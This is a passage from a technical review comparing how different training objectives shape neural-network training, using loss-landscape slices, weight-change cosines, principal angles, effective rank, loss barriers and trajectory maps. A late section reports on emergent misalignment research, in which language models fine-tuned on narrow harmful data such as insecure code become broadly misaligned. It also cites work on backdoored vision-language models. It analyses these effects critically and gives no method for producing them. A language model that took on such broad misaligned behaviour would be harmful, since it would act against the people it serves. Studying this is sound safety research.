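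The barrier is consistent with their more direct test, in which they measured the loss along the line between the actual start and end points of training, as Goodfellow and colleagues had done. For the rod, the loss fell steadily in all 60 trials, 30 for each objective. For the disc, it fell steadily in all ten trials that used the energy, but in the trials that used the squared residual, one line had a flat stretch and another had a small barrier.

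### Slices with the same centre and directions

The better evidence for similar landscapes comes from random slices around the shared starting point. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard drew nine slices per objective for each problem. For the rod, they used the same random directions for both objectives, so the maps are comparable, and the two sets showed the same qualitative features. For the disc, they write that the gradient directions agree "to a large extent".

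Random directions are poor for showing a path, but they are useful for comparing two gradients at one point. If the gradients are at an angle $\varphi$, the two losses slope the same way along a random direction with probability

$$1 - \frac{\varphi}{180^\circ}$$

Two perpendicular gradients give slopes of the same sign along half of all directions, and gradients 20 degrees apart do so along 89%. Nine planes contain at most 18 separate directions. The signs would match along all 18 about 12% of the time if the gradients were 20 degrees apart, but only about once in 260,000 times if they were perpendicular. The evidence is weaker if the planes reuse directions, since five directions are enough to make nine pairs. It is also limited because Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard compared the maps by eye. Their slices suggest that the two gradients are far from perpendicular at the start of training, but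 cannot show that they are parallel there or stay close later.

Further slices, centred on the trained networks, all looked convex. But a slice centred on a minimum has to look like a bowl or a trough close to its centre, because the loss cannot fall in any direction from there. These slices therefore show only how far the bowl extends. For the rod, they cover one unit in each direction, compared with a length of about 8 for the whole parameter vector. The loss was not convex away from the solution. At the start of training on the rod, the most negative curvature was between about −10 and −100.

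### Similarities that come from the network

Several other tests gave similar results for both objectives, but many of these similarities would appear with almost any pair of objectives. Both losses depend on the parameters only through $u$, so a parameter change that leaves $u$ unchanged changes neither loss.

The last layer of the rod network adds up 20 learned functions, of which only 11 were independent after training on the energy and 13 after training on the squared residual. The weights on the redundant functions can therefore change indefinitely along a straight line without affecting the output. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard also took 500 steps away from each solution, always in the flattest direction. The endpoints were about 20 units away, two and a half times the length of the solution vector, and the loss had changed by less than a billionth.

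This limits what we could learn even from the full-dimensional distance between the two endpoints. The energy and squared-residual networks might be 20 units apart and still compute nearly the same $u$.

For each objective, the paper also trained two networks from different starting points and looked for a path between them. The straight line crossed a high loss barrier, but the loss stayed flat along a curved path. The paper tested only pairs trained on the same objective. A curved path from an energy solution to a squared-residual solution, with both losses low throughout, would have been more relevant to the comparison.

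In another test they restricted training to a random subspace, using the same one for both objectives. Ten dimensions were enough to reach the usual final loss on the rod, and about 50 gave nearly the usual loss on the disc. This shows that good solutions are plentiful. They could also have compared the two runs' positions within this subspace without losing any information, but they compared only the losses.

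### Where the two objectives differ

Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard compared the energy and the squared residual while holding the parameters at a fixed distance from the origin. They rescaled the parameter vector to a chosen length $R$ after every Adam step, testing ten lengths with five runs each. Training failed with both objectives when $R$ was small. With the energy, the final loss was about the same at every length from 10 upwards. With the squared residual, it was clearly lower between 10 and 30 than at greater lengths.

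Part of this difference may come from the measuring scale. A small, rapidly oscillating error such as $w = 0.01\sin(10\pi x)$ raises the energy by about 0.025, which is hard to see when the minimum is about −13.7, but it raises the squared residual from 0 to about 24. Networks with equally poor fits could look similar on the energy scale and very different on the residual scale. Measuring the error in $u$ for both sets of runs would separate the effect on training from the effect of the scale.

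The objectives also respond differently to random sampling. The rod maps described so far used a fixed grid of 100 points to calculate the integrals. When Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard instead used 100 random points, with a new set drawn for each spot on the map, the squared-residual bowl became rough but remained visible, while the energy map looked like noise.

The exact solution satisfies the equation at every point, so its squared residual is zero wherever it is sampled. The energy's integrand varies widely along the rod even at the solution. For the solution they used, estimating the energy from 100 random points gives a standard error of about 4, which is large compared with −13.7. They found that the variance at the solution was five orders of magnitude larger for the energy than for the squared residual. Practitioners often train such networks with random points. Sampling noise would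 then keep an energy run moving around its minimum, whereas the noise in the squared residual fades as the fit improves.

The two objectives also behaved differently under plain gradient descent, with no sampling noise. On the rod, the squared residual started at around 1,000 and oscillated early in training because its steep slopes made the steps too large. The energy fell smoothly but stopped slightly above the value that Adam reached. On the disc, gradient descent got stuck on the energy with both a large and a small network, but not on the squared residual. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard say it is not clear which differences between the landscapes explain this. The maps of the two objectives look similar despite these different outcomes. The trajectory plots all used Adam, which largely cancels differences in scale, so they would tend to hide such an effect.

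### Planes through two optimisers' endpoints

In *An empirical analysis of the optimization of deep network loss surfaces*, Im, Tao and Branson (2016) kept the objective fixed and changed the optimiser. They trained image classifiers with five standard optimisers, including Adam and plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and with some variants of their own. The runs had the same initial weights, batches and random choices during training. For each pair of optimisers, they plotted the loss on the plane through the initial weights and the two runs' final weights.

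A region of high loss separated the endpoints in every pair. The plane passes exactly through both endpoints, so it contains the whole line between them, and the barrier on that line is not an effect of projection. However, the plane can't show whether a path through the full space avoids the barrier. Im and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the endpoints as lying in different basins of the slice and adding that a minimum in the slice is suggestive but not conclusive evidence of a minimum in the full space.

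Later work supports this caution. *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis* is part of a line of research that has found curved low-loss paths between separately trained networks. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026) compares optimisers including SGD and BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the loss. For four architectures, it measures the barriers along 300 curved low-loss paths between pairs of solutions from each optimiser. These paths join solutions from the same optimiser, so they do not directly show whether such a path could join the endpoints that Im and colleagues compared.

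The barriers are also weak evidence that the choice of optimiser matters. Im and colleagues found that runs of the same optimiser from different starting points also ended in separate minima on the slices they plotted. Using the same starting point and data order does not remove the problem, since Kwok and colleagues later produced a barrier by changing a single initial weight. We should therefore expect a barrier between two optimisers' endpoints even if the optimisers have no lasting preference for different solutions.

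Im and colleagues suggest that the runs separate because different optimisers descend in different directions from saddle points. Their planes pass through the starting point and the two endpoints, but don't show where the runs separated or whether there was a saddle point there. The plots from their experiments that switched optimisers partway through training don't show this either, because they also show the loss between final networks.

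They have stronger evidence that the shape of the loss around the endpoint is characteristic of the optimiser. Repeated runs of the same optimiser from different starts gave similar shapes, while other optimisers gave different ones. On one network, Adam ended much farther from the start than SGD did. The horizontal axis of the plots often ran from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, which makes the basin of a run that moved farther look narrower than it is. After converting to actual distances, they still found wider basins for Adam than for SGD on two networks trained on CIFAR-10, but on a smaller network that recognised handwritten digits, Adam's was the narrowest. Repeated runs varied much more without batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the signals inside a network.

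Im and colleagues compared the networks' outputs to check whether the endpoints were the same network with its units reordered. Networks from different optimisers gave different labels to about 8% of the validation images, although each was wrong on only about 11%. This disagreement rules out reordering. They give no matching figure for two runs of the same optimiser, so we can't tell how much of the 8% is due to the optimiser.

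### The same loss function on altered data

*How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025) compares training on clean data with training on "unlearnable" examples, using the same network and loss formula. Unlearnable examples are images that people alter slightly to stop others from training useful models on them. A network trained on them usually does badly on normal images. Because a loss landscape depends on the dataset, these are in effect two different objectives.

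The paper's main plot is for a single-layer classifier with 12 inputs and 10 outputs, trained on 5,000 artificial examples. The model is this small because a plane represents fewer parameters more faithfully. The paper also reports results for LeNet-5 trained on handwritten digits. In both cases, the first two principal components explained more than 90% of the variance.

One of the two conclusions Ye and colleagues drew from the plots is that only a few key parameters learn normally on altered data. This confuses principal components with parameters, as does their label for the axes, "top 2 parameters". A principal component is a weighted combination of all the parameters. If 120 weights all grew at the same rate, one component would explain 100% of the variance even though every weight had changed equally. A high explained variance therefore cannot show that only a few parameters matter.

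Ye and colleagues also conclude that the run on altered data at first approaches the global optimum and then gradually moves away. This is hard to accept as a description of the actual run, because the single-layer model's loss is convex, and gradient descent with small enough steps never moves away from a minimum of the convex loss it is minimising. The apparent detour could come from noise in the batches, from steps that are too large or from the projection, since even a random walk turns back along its second principal component. If the optimum belongs to the clean data, moving away from it would be unsurprising, because the run was minimising a different loss. They describe running PCA on an optimisation path and do not mention a plane shared by both runs, so the positions of the two runs may not be comparable either.

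They use the plots mainly to motivate a measure that doesn't require a two-dimensional projection. For each layer, they find the largest change in loss that a small change to the weights can cause, then count the "learnable" parameters, those for which this change exceeds a threshold. On CIFAR-10, five of six methods for making data unlearnable reduced the count to less than half its value for clean data. On a subset of ImageNet, however, five of the six raised it above the value for clean data, although test accuracy fell from 69% to 5% or less. A flatter loss therefore doesn't explain in general why networks fail to learn from such data.

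### Two language-model runs on a shared plane

Cheng and colleagues avoid the problem of separate planes. They project their one-loss run and their two-stage run (supervised fine-tuning, then DAPO, a reinforcement-learning method related to GRPO) into one shared subspace, and repeat the measurements with more dimensions:

| | 2 components | 5 components | 10 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 82.9% | 91.6% | 96.0% |
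| Path length ÷ start-to-end distance, one loss | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Path length ÷ start-to-end distance, two stages | 1.22 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| Total turning, one loss | 58° | 70° | 71° |
| Total turning, two stages | 369° | 296° | 291° |

The extra dimensions narrow the gap in turning but do not remove it, so the difference isn't limited to one badly chosen plane. The ratio of path length to straight-line distance is more reliable than total turning, which gives a tiny step as much weight as a long one. A run that jitters in place can turn through hundreds of degrees. The two-stage path is about 20% longer than a straight line, and the other path is about 2% longer. The two-stage path turns sharply where the objective changes, which makes the turn easier to interpret.

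Neither measure shows how far apart the two runs are, because each describes a single path. The runs also differ in their training data as well as their objectives. The plotted one-loss run trained on incorrect demonstrations, answers from the original model and answers saved from earlier in training, none of which the two-stage run used. When Cheng and colleagues gave their method the same correct demonstrations as the two-stage run and the same amount of newly generated data, its average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 42.4%, compared with 42.2% for the two-stage run. With all the extra data, its accuracy was 44.6%. Nearly all of the gain in accuracy therefore came from the data, and the plot cannot show how much the data also contributed to the straighter path.

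### Curves that coincide by construction

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) plots curves for RLHF and DPO that coincide exactly. This is the closest match between two objectives in any of these works, but it is not an experimental result. The curves show regret, which here means the reward lost by choosing the answer that the learned reward model ranks highest instead of the truly best one. The simulation is small, with six possible answers. In each of 200 rounds, the current policy produces two answers, a simulated judge picks one, and the program refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far.

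Kang's DPO and RLHF curves plot the same data from the same runs, so the difference between them is zero "by construction". Kang explains this in the appendix and says that the overlay is not an independent empirical comparison. In the main text, however, Kang writes that the curves are visually indistinguishable, as the theory predicts, which a reader could take as experimental support.

The theory behind the overlay is sound but covers less than the plot appears to show. For any reward function $R$, let $\pi_R$ be the optimal policy for $R$ under the KL penalty. Kang proves that on any set of pairwise comparisons, the DPO loss of $\pi_R$ equals the reward-fitting loss of $R$. If both methods use the same data, find the exact minimum in every round, and choose the same minimum when there are several, they produce the same sequence of policies. Kang states that this does not extend to approximate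 implementations. The result also covers only the policy reached at the end of each round, not the training path within it.

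## Comparing weight changes in all dimensions

A researcher can check whether two runs moved in the same direction by taking the dot product of their weight changes, without drawing a plane. This uses every parameter and takes one pass through two lists of numbers, while a contour map takes thousands of network evaluations and keeps only two dimensions. The usual full-dimensional measures are the cosine, principal angles, effective rank and the loss barrier. Each measures something different, although people often quote them together as if they were interchangeable.

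### Cosine between weight changes

Let $\Delta$ be a run's total weight change, its final parameter vector minus its first. The cosine between two changes is

$$\cos(\Delta_A, \Delta_B) = \frac{\Delta_A\cdot\Delta_B}{|\Delta_A|\,|\Delta_B|}$$

The cosine similarity between two weight changes is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It is 0.83 for the two example runs that coincided on the plane $z = 0$.

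Two weight changes can differ more than a cosine near 1 seems to suggest. The part of one change that is perpendicular to the other has a length equal to $\sqrt{1 - \cos^2}$ of the whole change, which is 24% at a cosine of 0.97 and 67% at 0.74. The cosine also does not depend on length, so a run that barely moved can have the same direction as one that moved a long way.

The comparison has to use weight changes, not the weights themselves. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, a study of eight language-model configurations, found that later training altered every weight tensor but left its mean cosine with the original above 0.99. Suppose two runs start from the same model and move in exactly opposite directions, each at right angles to the starting parameter vector and by a tenth of that vector's length. Their final weights have a cosine of 0.98 even though their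 weight changes have a cosine of −1.

### Principal angles

Principal angles compare sets of directions. A singular value decomposition (SVD) writes the change to one weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each piece maps one input direction $v_i$ to one output direction $u_i$, with a strength given by the singular value $\sigma_i$. A researcher takes the $k$ input directions with the largest singular values from each run as the columns of two matrices, $V_A$ and $V_B$. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) explains that the singular values of $V_A^\top V_B$ are the cosines of the principal angles between the subspaces these columns span. The smallest principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. For example, two planes in three-dimensional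 space that meet at 40 degrees have principal angles of 0 and 40 degrees, because they share the line where they meet.

Two runs can use the same subspace in different ways. The matrices

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & -1\end{pmatrix}$$

have the same input and output subspaces, so all their principal angles are zero, but their dot product is also zero.

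The largest angle can overstate the difference between two weight changes. *Essential Subspace Merging for Multi-Task Learning* (2026) points out that it depends only on the least-aligned direction, however little that direction contributes to the change. Chance also affects both angles, since two random 10-dimensional subspaces of a 1,000-dimensional space have a smallest angle of about 80 degrees and a largest angle of almost 90.

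The choice of $k$ can make the measure uninformative. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) compares the weight matrices of a base model and a fine-tuned one using all their singular vectors. If the matrices have full rank, the singular vectors on the shorter side span the whole space, so by the standard definition every angle between the two subspaces is zero there, regardless of how training changed the weights.

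### Effective rank

Effective rank measures how many directions share a weight change. The usual formula, which *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) traces to Roy and Vetterli, turns the singular values into shares and takes the exponential of their entropy:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \log q_i\Big), \qquad q_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

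Four equal singular values give 4, and the values 10, 1, 1 and 1 give 2.2.

Like explained variance, effective rank describes one run at a time, so two changes with the same effective rank can be perpendicular. A difference in effective rank does show that two changes have different shapes. For example, *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning produced the most concentrated changes of the objectives it compared. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* recommends dividing each value by the value for random noise, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a rank is low.

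### Loss barriers

Researchers measure the height of a loss barrier in two ways. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) subtracts the average error of the two endpoints from the highest error on the straight line between them. *REPAIR* (2022) instead subtracts, at each point, the value that a steady change from one endpoint to the other would give:

$$B = \max_{0\le\lambda\le1}\Big[L\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A + \lambda\theta_B\big) - (1-\lambda)L(\theta_A) - \lambda L(\theta_B)\Big]$$

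The two definitions agree if the endpoints have equal losses, a condition that *BUMP* (2026) states for using the average. If the loss climbs steadily from 2 to 8, there is no bump and the *REPAIR* barrier is 0, but the average-based barrier is 3. When comparing two objectives, the choice of loss also matters, because a line can be flat for one loss and have a barrier for the other.

Networks in the same low-loss region can still compute different functions, so *Flat oceans* (2026) separately measures how outputs change along the line. A barrier is weak evidence that two networks compute different functions, because reordering a network's hidden units can create one without changing its function. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) conjectures that barriers and functional differences are more closely linked after fine-tuning. In its experiments, when a barrier separated a fine-tuned image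 classifier from the original, the two also relied on different cues in the images.

| Measure | Claim it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of total changes | The runs end in the same direction from the start | How far they went, and by what path |
| Principal angles | The runs use the same set of directions | How they combine those directions |
| Effective rank | The changes are equally concentrated | Which directions they use |
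| Loss barrier | The runs end in one low-loss region | Whether the networks give the same outputs |

None of these measures tests for parallel gradients or a shared path, because they all compare endpoints.

### Six losses on the same answers

*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) applied all four measures to six ways of training a language model on mathematics. Nikolich and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, on answers written by a stronger model. The stronger model wrote four answers to each of about 40,000 questions, and a program marked each answer right or wrong. The researchers used LoRA on the attention matrices only, started every run from the same LoRA weights, and compared the runs after 1,000 steps.

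SFT trained on all the answers, right and wrong. RFT dropped the wrong ones, and RIFT weighted each answer by its reward. DFT multiplied the loss on each token by the model's own probability for that token. Offline GRPO weighted each answer by its reward relative to the other answers to the same question, and DPO used pairs of a right and a wrong answer.

| Loss | Cosine with SFT | Smallest of ten principal angles | Largest of ten | Effective rank |
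|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | 0° | 0° | about 16 |
| RFT | 0.98 | 7° | 36° | about 16 |
| RIFT | 0.97 | 8° | 40° | about 16 |
| Offline GRPO | 0.74 | 19° | 76° | 14.8 |
| DFT | 0.57 | 27° | 85° | about 16 |
| DPO | 0.06 | 55° | 90° | 24.5 |

The angles are medians over 144 matrices and refer to output directions. In later runs with a uniform set-up, the cosines among SFT, RFT and RIFT were between 0.94 and 0.98. The geometry was similar for a second model, Llama-3.2-3B. In a conference abstract, Nikolich and colleagues conclude that most offline reinforcement learning for reasoning is "SFT in disguise".

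Part of the agreement among SFT, RFT and RIFT may come from the data. If nearly all the answers were right, SFT and RFT trained on almost the same examples, and their cosine would be close to 1 for that reason alone. Nikolich and colleagues don't report the share of wrong answers, but they report only about 1,800 DPO pairs, compared with 75,000 rows for the other losses. Each pair needs a right and a wrong answer to the same question, so questions that had both may have been uncommon.

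The intermediate position of offline GRPO follows partly from its formula. With $\ell_i$ as the SFT loss on answer $i$, $r_i$ as its reward and $\bar r$ as the average reward for that question, the loss is

$$\sum_i (r_i - \bar r + 0.1)\,\ell_i = \sum_i (r_i - \bar r)\,\ell_i + 0.1\sum_i \ell_i$$

The last term is the SFT loss times 0.1, and it is the only term left when the answers to a question are all right or all wrong. A constant other than 0.1 would probably have given a different cosine.

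DFT differs from SFT only in multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability, yet the direction of its weight change differed more from SFT's than offline GRPO's did. Nikolich and colleagues call this the surprise of the study. The added factor shrinks the loss most on unlikely tokens, although they describe it as giving less weight to confident ones. The result is less surprising because DFT in effect maximises the sum of the token probabilities, while SFT maximises the sum of their logarithms. The gradients of these sums generally point in different directions, as with $p$ and $\log p$ earlier.

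### What a second seed changes

All these runs used the same random seed. When Nikolich and colleagues trained with the same loss and two different seeds, the cosine between the weight changes was only 0.07 at the lowest learning rate and 0.36 at the highest. At the lowest rate, changing the seed lowered the cosine about as much as replacing SFT with DPO did.

LoRA explains most of this. It writes the change as a product $BA$, where $A$ starts as a random matrix and $B$ as zero. Early in training $A$ has barely moved, so the change can respond only to the 32 input directions that $A$ happened to start with, and another seed supplies 32 others. For two changes that each consist of one piece, $uv^\top$ and $u'v'^\top$, the cosine is a product:

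$$\cos = (u\cdot u')\,(v\cdot v')$$

Across seeds, the strongest output directions had a cosine similarity of 0.99 and the strongest input directions 0.07. The product of the two similarities is 0.07, which matches the cosine that Nikolich and colleagues measured. They also found almost no barrier between the two seeds, with the loss only 0.004 higher at the midpoint. They call the two networks functionally the same solution, but the lack of a barrier doesn't establish that.

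DPO's low cosine with SFT comes mostly from the output side, where the two SFT seeds agreed almost perfectly. The strongest input directions of DPO and SFT had a cosine of about 0.68, but their strongest output directions had one of only 0.11. By the same formula, the overall cosine should be about the product of these, 0.07, which is close to the measured 0.06.

This is the best evidence in the study that DPO did something different, but the study has no baseline comparing two DPO runs. AlexWortega's *Capability Vectors*, the public release of the trained LoRA weights, lists two seeds for SFT and RFT but only one for DPO. If the output directions of two DPO runs also differed, the 0.11 would be much weaker evidence.

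The DPO and SFT runs share at least part of one direction in a typical matrix. The smallest angle between their subspaces has a median of 55 degrees, while random subspaces of this size would give 80 or more. Nikolich and colleagues write that essentially every module is orthogonal at every singular index, but they base this on the largest angle, which is close to 90 degrees and would be for random subspaces too.

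### Learning rate, data and distance

Nikolich and colleagues trained DPO with a tenth of the learning rate of the other losses, because DPO diverged at higher rates. To test the effect of such a difference, they increased SFT's learning rate tenfold. The resulting weight change was only about three times as long and had a cosine similarity of about 0.55 with the original. They therefore attribute the distinctness of DPO's weight change to the loss and the optimiser settings together.

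The turn could appear even if SFT followed the same path at both learning rates. In gradient flow, a higher learning rate only takes a run further along the same path in the same number of steps. If that path bends, the two endpoints lie in different directions from the starting point. Real training departs from gradient flow, so the paths probably did differ somewhat, but intermediate checkpoints would be needed to tell whether the runs took different paths or traveled different distances along the same one. The same ambiguity affects the comparison between SFT and DPO.

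The amount of data also differed, although the examples for each loss came from a common pool of answers. With batches of 32, a run of 1,000 steps uses 32,000 examples. DPO would have gone through its 1,800 pairs about 18 times, while SFT would have seen less than half of its 75,000 rows.

DPO's weight change was also only one-thirteenth as long as SFT's, which may largely explain why DPO preserved an ability that the other five losses damaged. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, the model scored 94.0% before this training, 93.5% after DPO, and 87% to 88% after the other losses. On AIME26, a set of 30 competition problems, the DPO-trained model scored 30.0% in the main experiment and 13.3% in a later one, a difference of five problems.

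DPO's higher effective rank should also be compared with a baseline. These LoRA changes can have a rank of at most 32, and random matrices of that rank would have an effective rank close to 32. DPO's 24.5 is closer to this random baseline than SFT's 16.

The same six losses might compare differently in full fine-tuning than they do with LoRA. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that training a product of two matrices has different dynamics from training the original matrix, and that LoRA works better when applied to all weight matrices than to attention alone.

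### The barrier in front of DPO

The evidence for a loss barrier between DPO and the other methods is weaker than the evidence from output directions. Nikolich and colleagues report losses of 3.82, 7.06 and 8.64 on the line from RIFT to DPO. They describe a sharp, non-monotonic barrier, but these values rise steadily to the last, which is DPO's own loss. RIFT's loss is 2.25, so a steady climb would count as a barrier of 3.2 under the average-based definition and zero under the one in *REPAIR*. The loss also climbs on the line from SFT to offline GRPO, from 2.06 to 4.93, yet Nikolich and colleagues describe that pair as sharing one basin.

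The test measures how much probability the model assigns to the bare final answer immediately after the question. The DPO model usually reasons at length first, so an immediate answer is unlikely, and its high loss does not mean that it was bad at mathematics. Nikolich and colleagues acknowledge this but maintain that interpolation destroys the solution.

A simpler explanation may be that the loss rises mainly because interpolating from RIFT to DPO undoes RIFT's training. DPO's weight change is so small that the DPO network is close to the original model, so the line from RIFT to DPO is nearly the line from RIFT back to the original model. The original model's loss on this test would help settle this, but the paper does not report it.

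### Online reinforcement learning

The first six losses were offline, meaning that the model trained on fixed answers. Nikolich and colleagues also trained with online GRPO and DAPO, which sample new answers from the model as it learns. Online GRPO's weight change was nearly perpendicular to SFT's, with a cosine of 0.025, and about a tenth as long. DAPO's was also nearly perpendicular to those of all the offline losses. They attribute this difference in direction to sampling from the current model, not to the group-relative loss.

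That may be right, but the experiment changes several things at once. The online GRPO run lasted 600 steps instead of 1,000, and the paper gives two different learning rates for it, neither equal to SFT's. If the online run used standard GRPO weights, it also lacked the constant that adds a tenth of the SFT loss to the offline version.

The cosine between online GRPO and DAPO was −0.16, although DAPO is a variant of GRPO and both runs sampled their own answers. Their weight changes were about as unaligned with each other as with SFT's. Near-perpendicular changes may be normal for any two short online runs, in which case the low cosine with SFT is weak evidence about the objective. *Capability Vectors* includes two seeds of each online method at three learning rates, so anyone can measure the missing baseline, which is the cosine between runs with the same objective.

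### Trajectory maps

Endpoint measures leave out the path. Singh, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Directionality of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks*, keep it by calculating the cosine between every pair of checkpoints in a run:

$$C_{ij} = \frac{\theta_i\cdot\theta_j}{|\theta_i|\,|\theta_j|}$$

They draw the result as a square grid of colours, which they call a trajectory map. PCA starts from a similar table of dot products but reduces it to two directions. A trajectory map shows the whole table, so it has no residual.

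For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the map of 91 checkpoints had three blocks, with edges where the learning rate dropped. The average cosine was 0.764. It rose to 0.901 without momentum and to 0.931 without weight decay. With both turned off, it rose to 0.979 and accuracy fell from 76% to 69%. Training on randomly relabelled images also lowered the average, so a low average isn't in itself a sign of good training.

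These cosines compare whole parameter vectors, so the starting weights inflate them. *Hallmarks of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks* (2024), an earlier version of the work, reports a cosine of 0.374 between two random initialisations of ResNet-50, because the scale parameters in its normalisation layers all start at 1. The starting weights also help to explain why the average cosine rises with model size in Pythia, a family of language models, from 0.65 at 14 million parameters to about 0.82 at 12 billion. Singh and colleagues prove that, in very wide networks, the changes made by training are small compared with the initial weights.

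Relative trajectory maps avoid this by subtracting the starting point from every checkpoint. Like PCA, they need a random-walk baseline. The cosine between a random walk's displacements after $s$ and $t$ steps, where $s < t$, is close to $\sqrt{s/t}$, and its average over the whole map is two-thirds. The average is higher if the steps shrink during the walk. It is about 0.81 if they follow ResNet-50's schedule, shrinking by a factor of ten after one-third and again after two-thirds of the run. Singh and colleagues found that ResNet-50's checkpoints were more closely aligned than even those of such a walk.

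Singh and colleagues also measured the angle between the weight changes of successive epochs. For much of training after the early phase, this angle was greater than 90 degrees, so each epoch partly reversed the one before. A random walk would give about 90 degrees. The projected path can look smooth despite these oscillations, because the reversals were small relative to the distance already covered and PCA mainly captures large, slow movements.

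### A map for two runs

Two runs can have identical trajectory maps without following the same path. The map records only angles within one run, and rotating the entire run into other dimensions leaves them unchanged. Comparing two objectives requires a table with one run's checkpoints as rows and the other's as columns, all measured from the shared start. For the example runs A and B, which followed exactly the same curve on the plane $z = 0$, the table is:

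| | B at time 0.5 | B at time 1 | B at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at time 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| A at time 1 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| A at the end | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

If B had followed A's path at a different speed, a table with closely spaced checkpoints would have entries near 1 along a curve from one corner to the other. Here no entry reaches 0.9. Even a cosine of 1 would not show that two checkpoints coincide, because they could lie at different distances from the start, so a report should give those distances alongside the table.

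For SFT at two learning rates, such a table could show whether the run with the higher rate followed a different path from the other run or went further along the same one.

### Different harmful data, overlapping changes

Research on emergent misalignment varies the data and keeps the training method fixed, the reverse of the six-loss study. Emergent misalignment occurs when a language model trained on a narrow harmful dataset, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour*, a 2025 workshop paper, found that different harmful datasets produced weight changes with relatively high cosine similarity and overlapping subspaces. Models made by linearly interpolating between the weights of two such models remained coherent and broadly misaligned. The paper concludes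 that the different tasks lead to the same set of directions in parameter space.

Weight changes can therefore overlap even when the training examples have little in common. How much we can learn about misalignment from this overlap depends on how much overlap harmless datasets would produce in the same set-up. The seed experiment calls for caution because a shared LoRA initialisation can raise the cosine similarity between any two runs, and separate initialisations can hide agreement between them. The paper also describes its interpolation result as functional equivalence, but two models can both be broadly misaligned and still give different answers, particularly on the narrow tasks they were trained on.

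The amount of agreement also depends on where researchers measure it. In a talk, Soligo (2025) reported cosines above 0.8 between misalignment directions in the activations, not the weights, of models trained on different datasets. The related paper *Convergent linear representations of emergent misalignment* reports that a minimal LoRA that changed the model along a single direction also caused misalignment, but that direction had a cosine of only 0.04 with the main misalignment direction.

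An overlap in weights may not cause the shared behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a subspace of activations linked to misalignment. Removing it from the activations throughout training eliminated misaligned answers. Removing it from the weight gradient, so that the trained matrices could not change along it, left the rate of misalignment at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% in an ordinary run. The two experiments trained different sets of matrices, so their results are not directly comparable. But the second shows that training can produce the same behaviour without moving the weights along the directions that seem to carry it. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* examined the broader idea that safe behaviour occupies its own separable part of weight space and, as its title indicates, rejected it.

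## Comparing predictions and internal representations

Networks with different architectures don't share a parameter space, so researchers can't take the dot product of their weight changes. Even within one architecture, parameter symmetries can place two networks that compute the same function far apart in parameter space. Researchers can avoid both problems by comparing the networks' outputs or internal activations on a fixed set of inputs. The result still depends on how they measure distance, much as a contour map of the loss depends on the plane they choose.

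### Predictions as coordinates

*The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2023) represents each checkpoint of an image classifier by the probabilities it gives to every class for every image. For the 50,000 training images and ten classes of CIFAR-10, this prediction space has 450,000 dimensions, because nine probabilities per image determine the tenth. At the point called "ignorance", every class has the same probability, and at the point called "truth", the correct class has a probability of 1. Untrained networks usually start near ignorance.

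The distance between two checkpoints $P$ and $Q$ is the Bhattacharyya distance, averaged over the $N$ images:

$$d_B(P, Q) = -\frac1N \sum_{n} \log \sum_{c} \sqrt{p_n(c)\, q_n(c)}$$

If $Q$ is the truth, the inner sum is the square root of the probability of the correct class, so the distance to the truth is half the usual cross-entropy loss. Ignorance, which assigns equal probability to all 10 classes, is $\tfrac12 \log 10 = 1.15$ from the truth. Two networks can have the same loss and still be far apart. For example, suppose one network predicts half of the images perfectly and assigns equal probabilities on the rest, while another does the same with the halves swapped. Each is 0.58 from the truth, but they are 1.15 from each other.

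Mao and colleagues compare runs at equal progress instead of equal training time, so that a fast run and a slow one do not look different if they pass through the same predictions. A checkpoint's progress, a number from 0 to 1, is the position of the point closest to it on the shortest path from ignorance to truth. Along this path, the network would learn all the images at the same rate. The distance between two runs is the average distance between their predictions at equal progress.

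To draw the checkpoints, they use intensive principal component analysis (InPCA), which starts from the table of pairwise distances. Unlike ordinary PCA, it can produce negative eigenvalues, and differences along those axes reduce the distance. On their CIFAR-10 map, the second axis is of this kind:

$$d_B = (\Delta x_1)^2 - (\Delta x_2)^2 + (\Delta x_3)^2 + \ldots$$

Two points that differ by 3 on each of the first two axes, and on no others, are therefore at distance zero. This means that distances on the map can be larger than the actual distances. Well-trained networks, for example, appear more than 4 units from the truth on the map, although their Bhattacharyya distance from it is below 0.2. For this reason, Mao and colleagues base their comparisons on the full table of distances and use the map only as an illustration.

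### Many networks, similar paths

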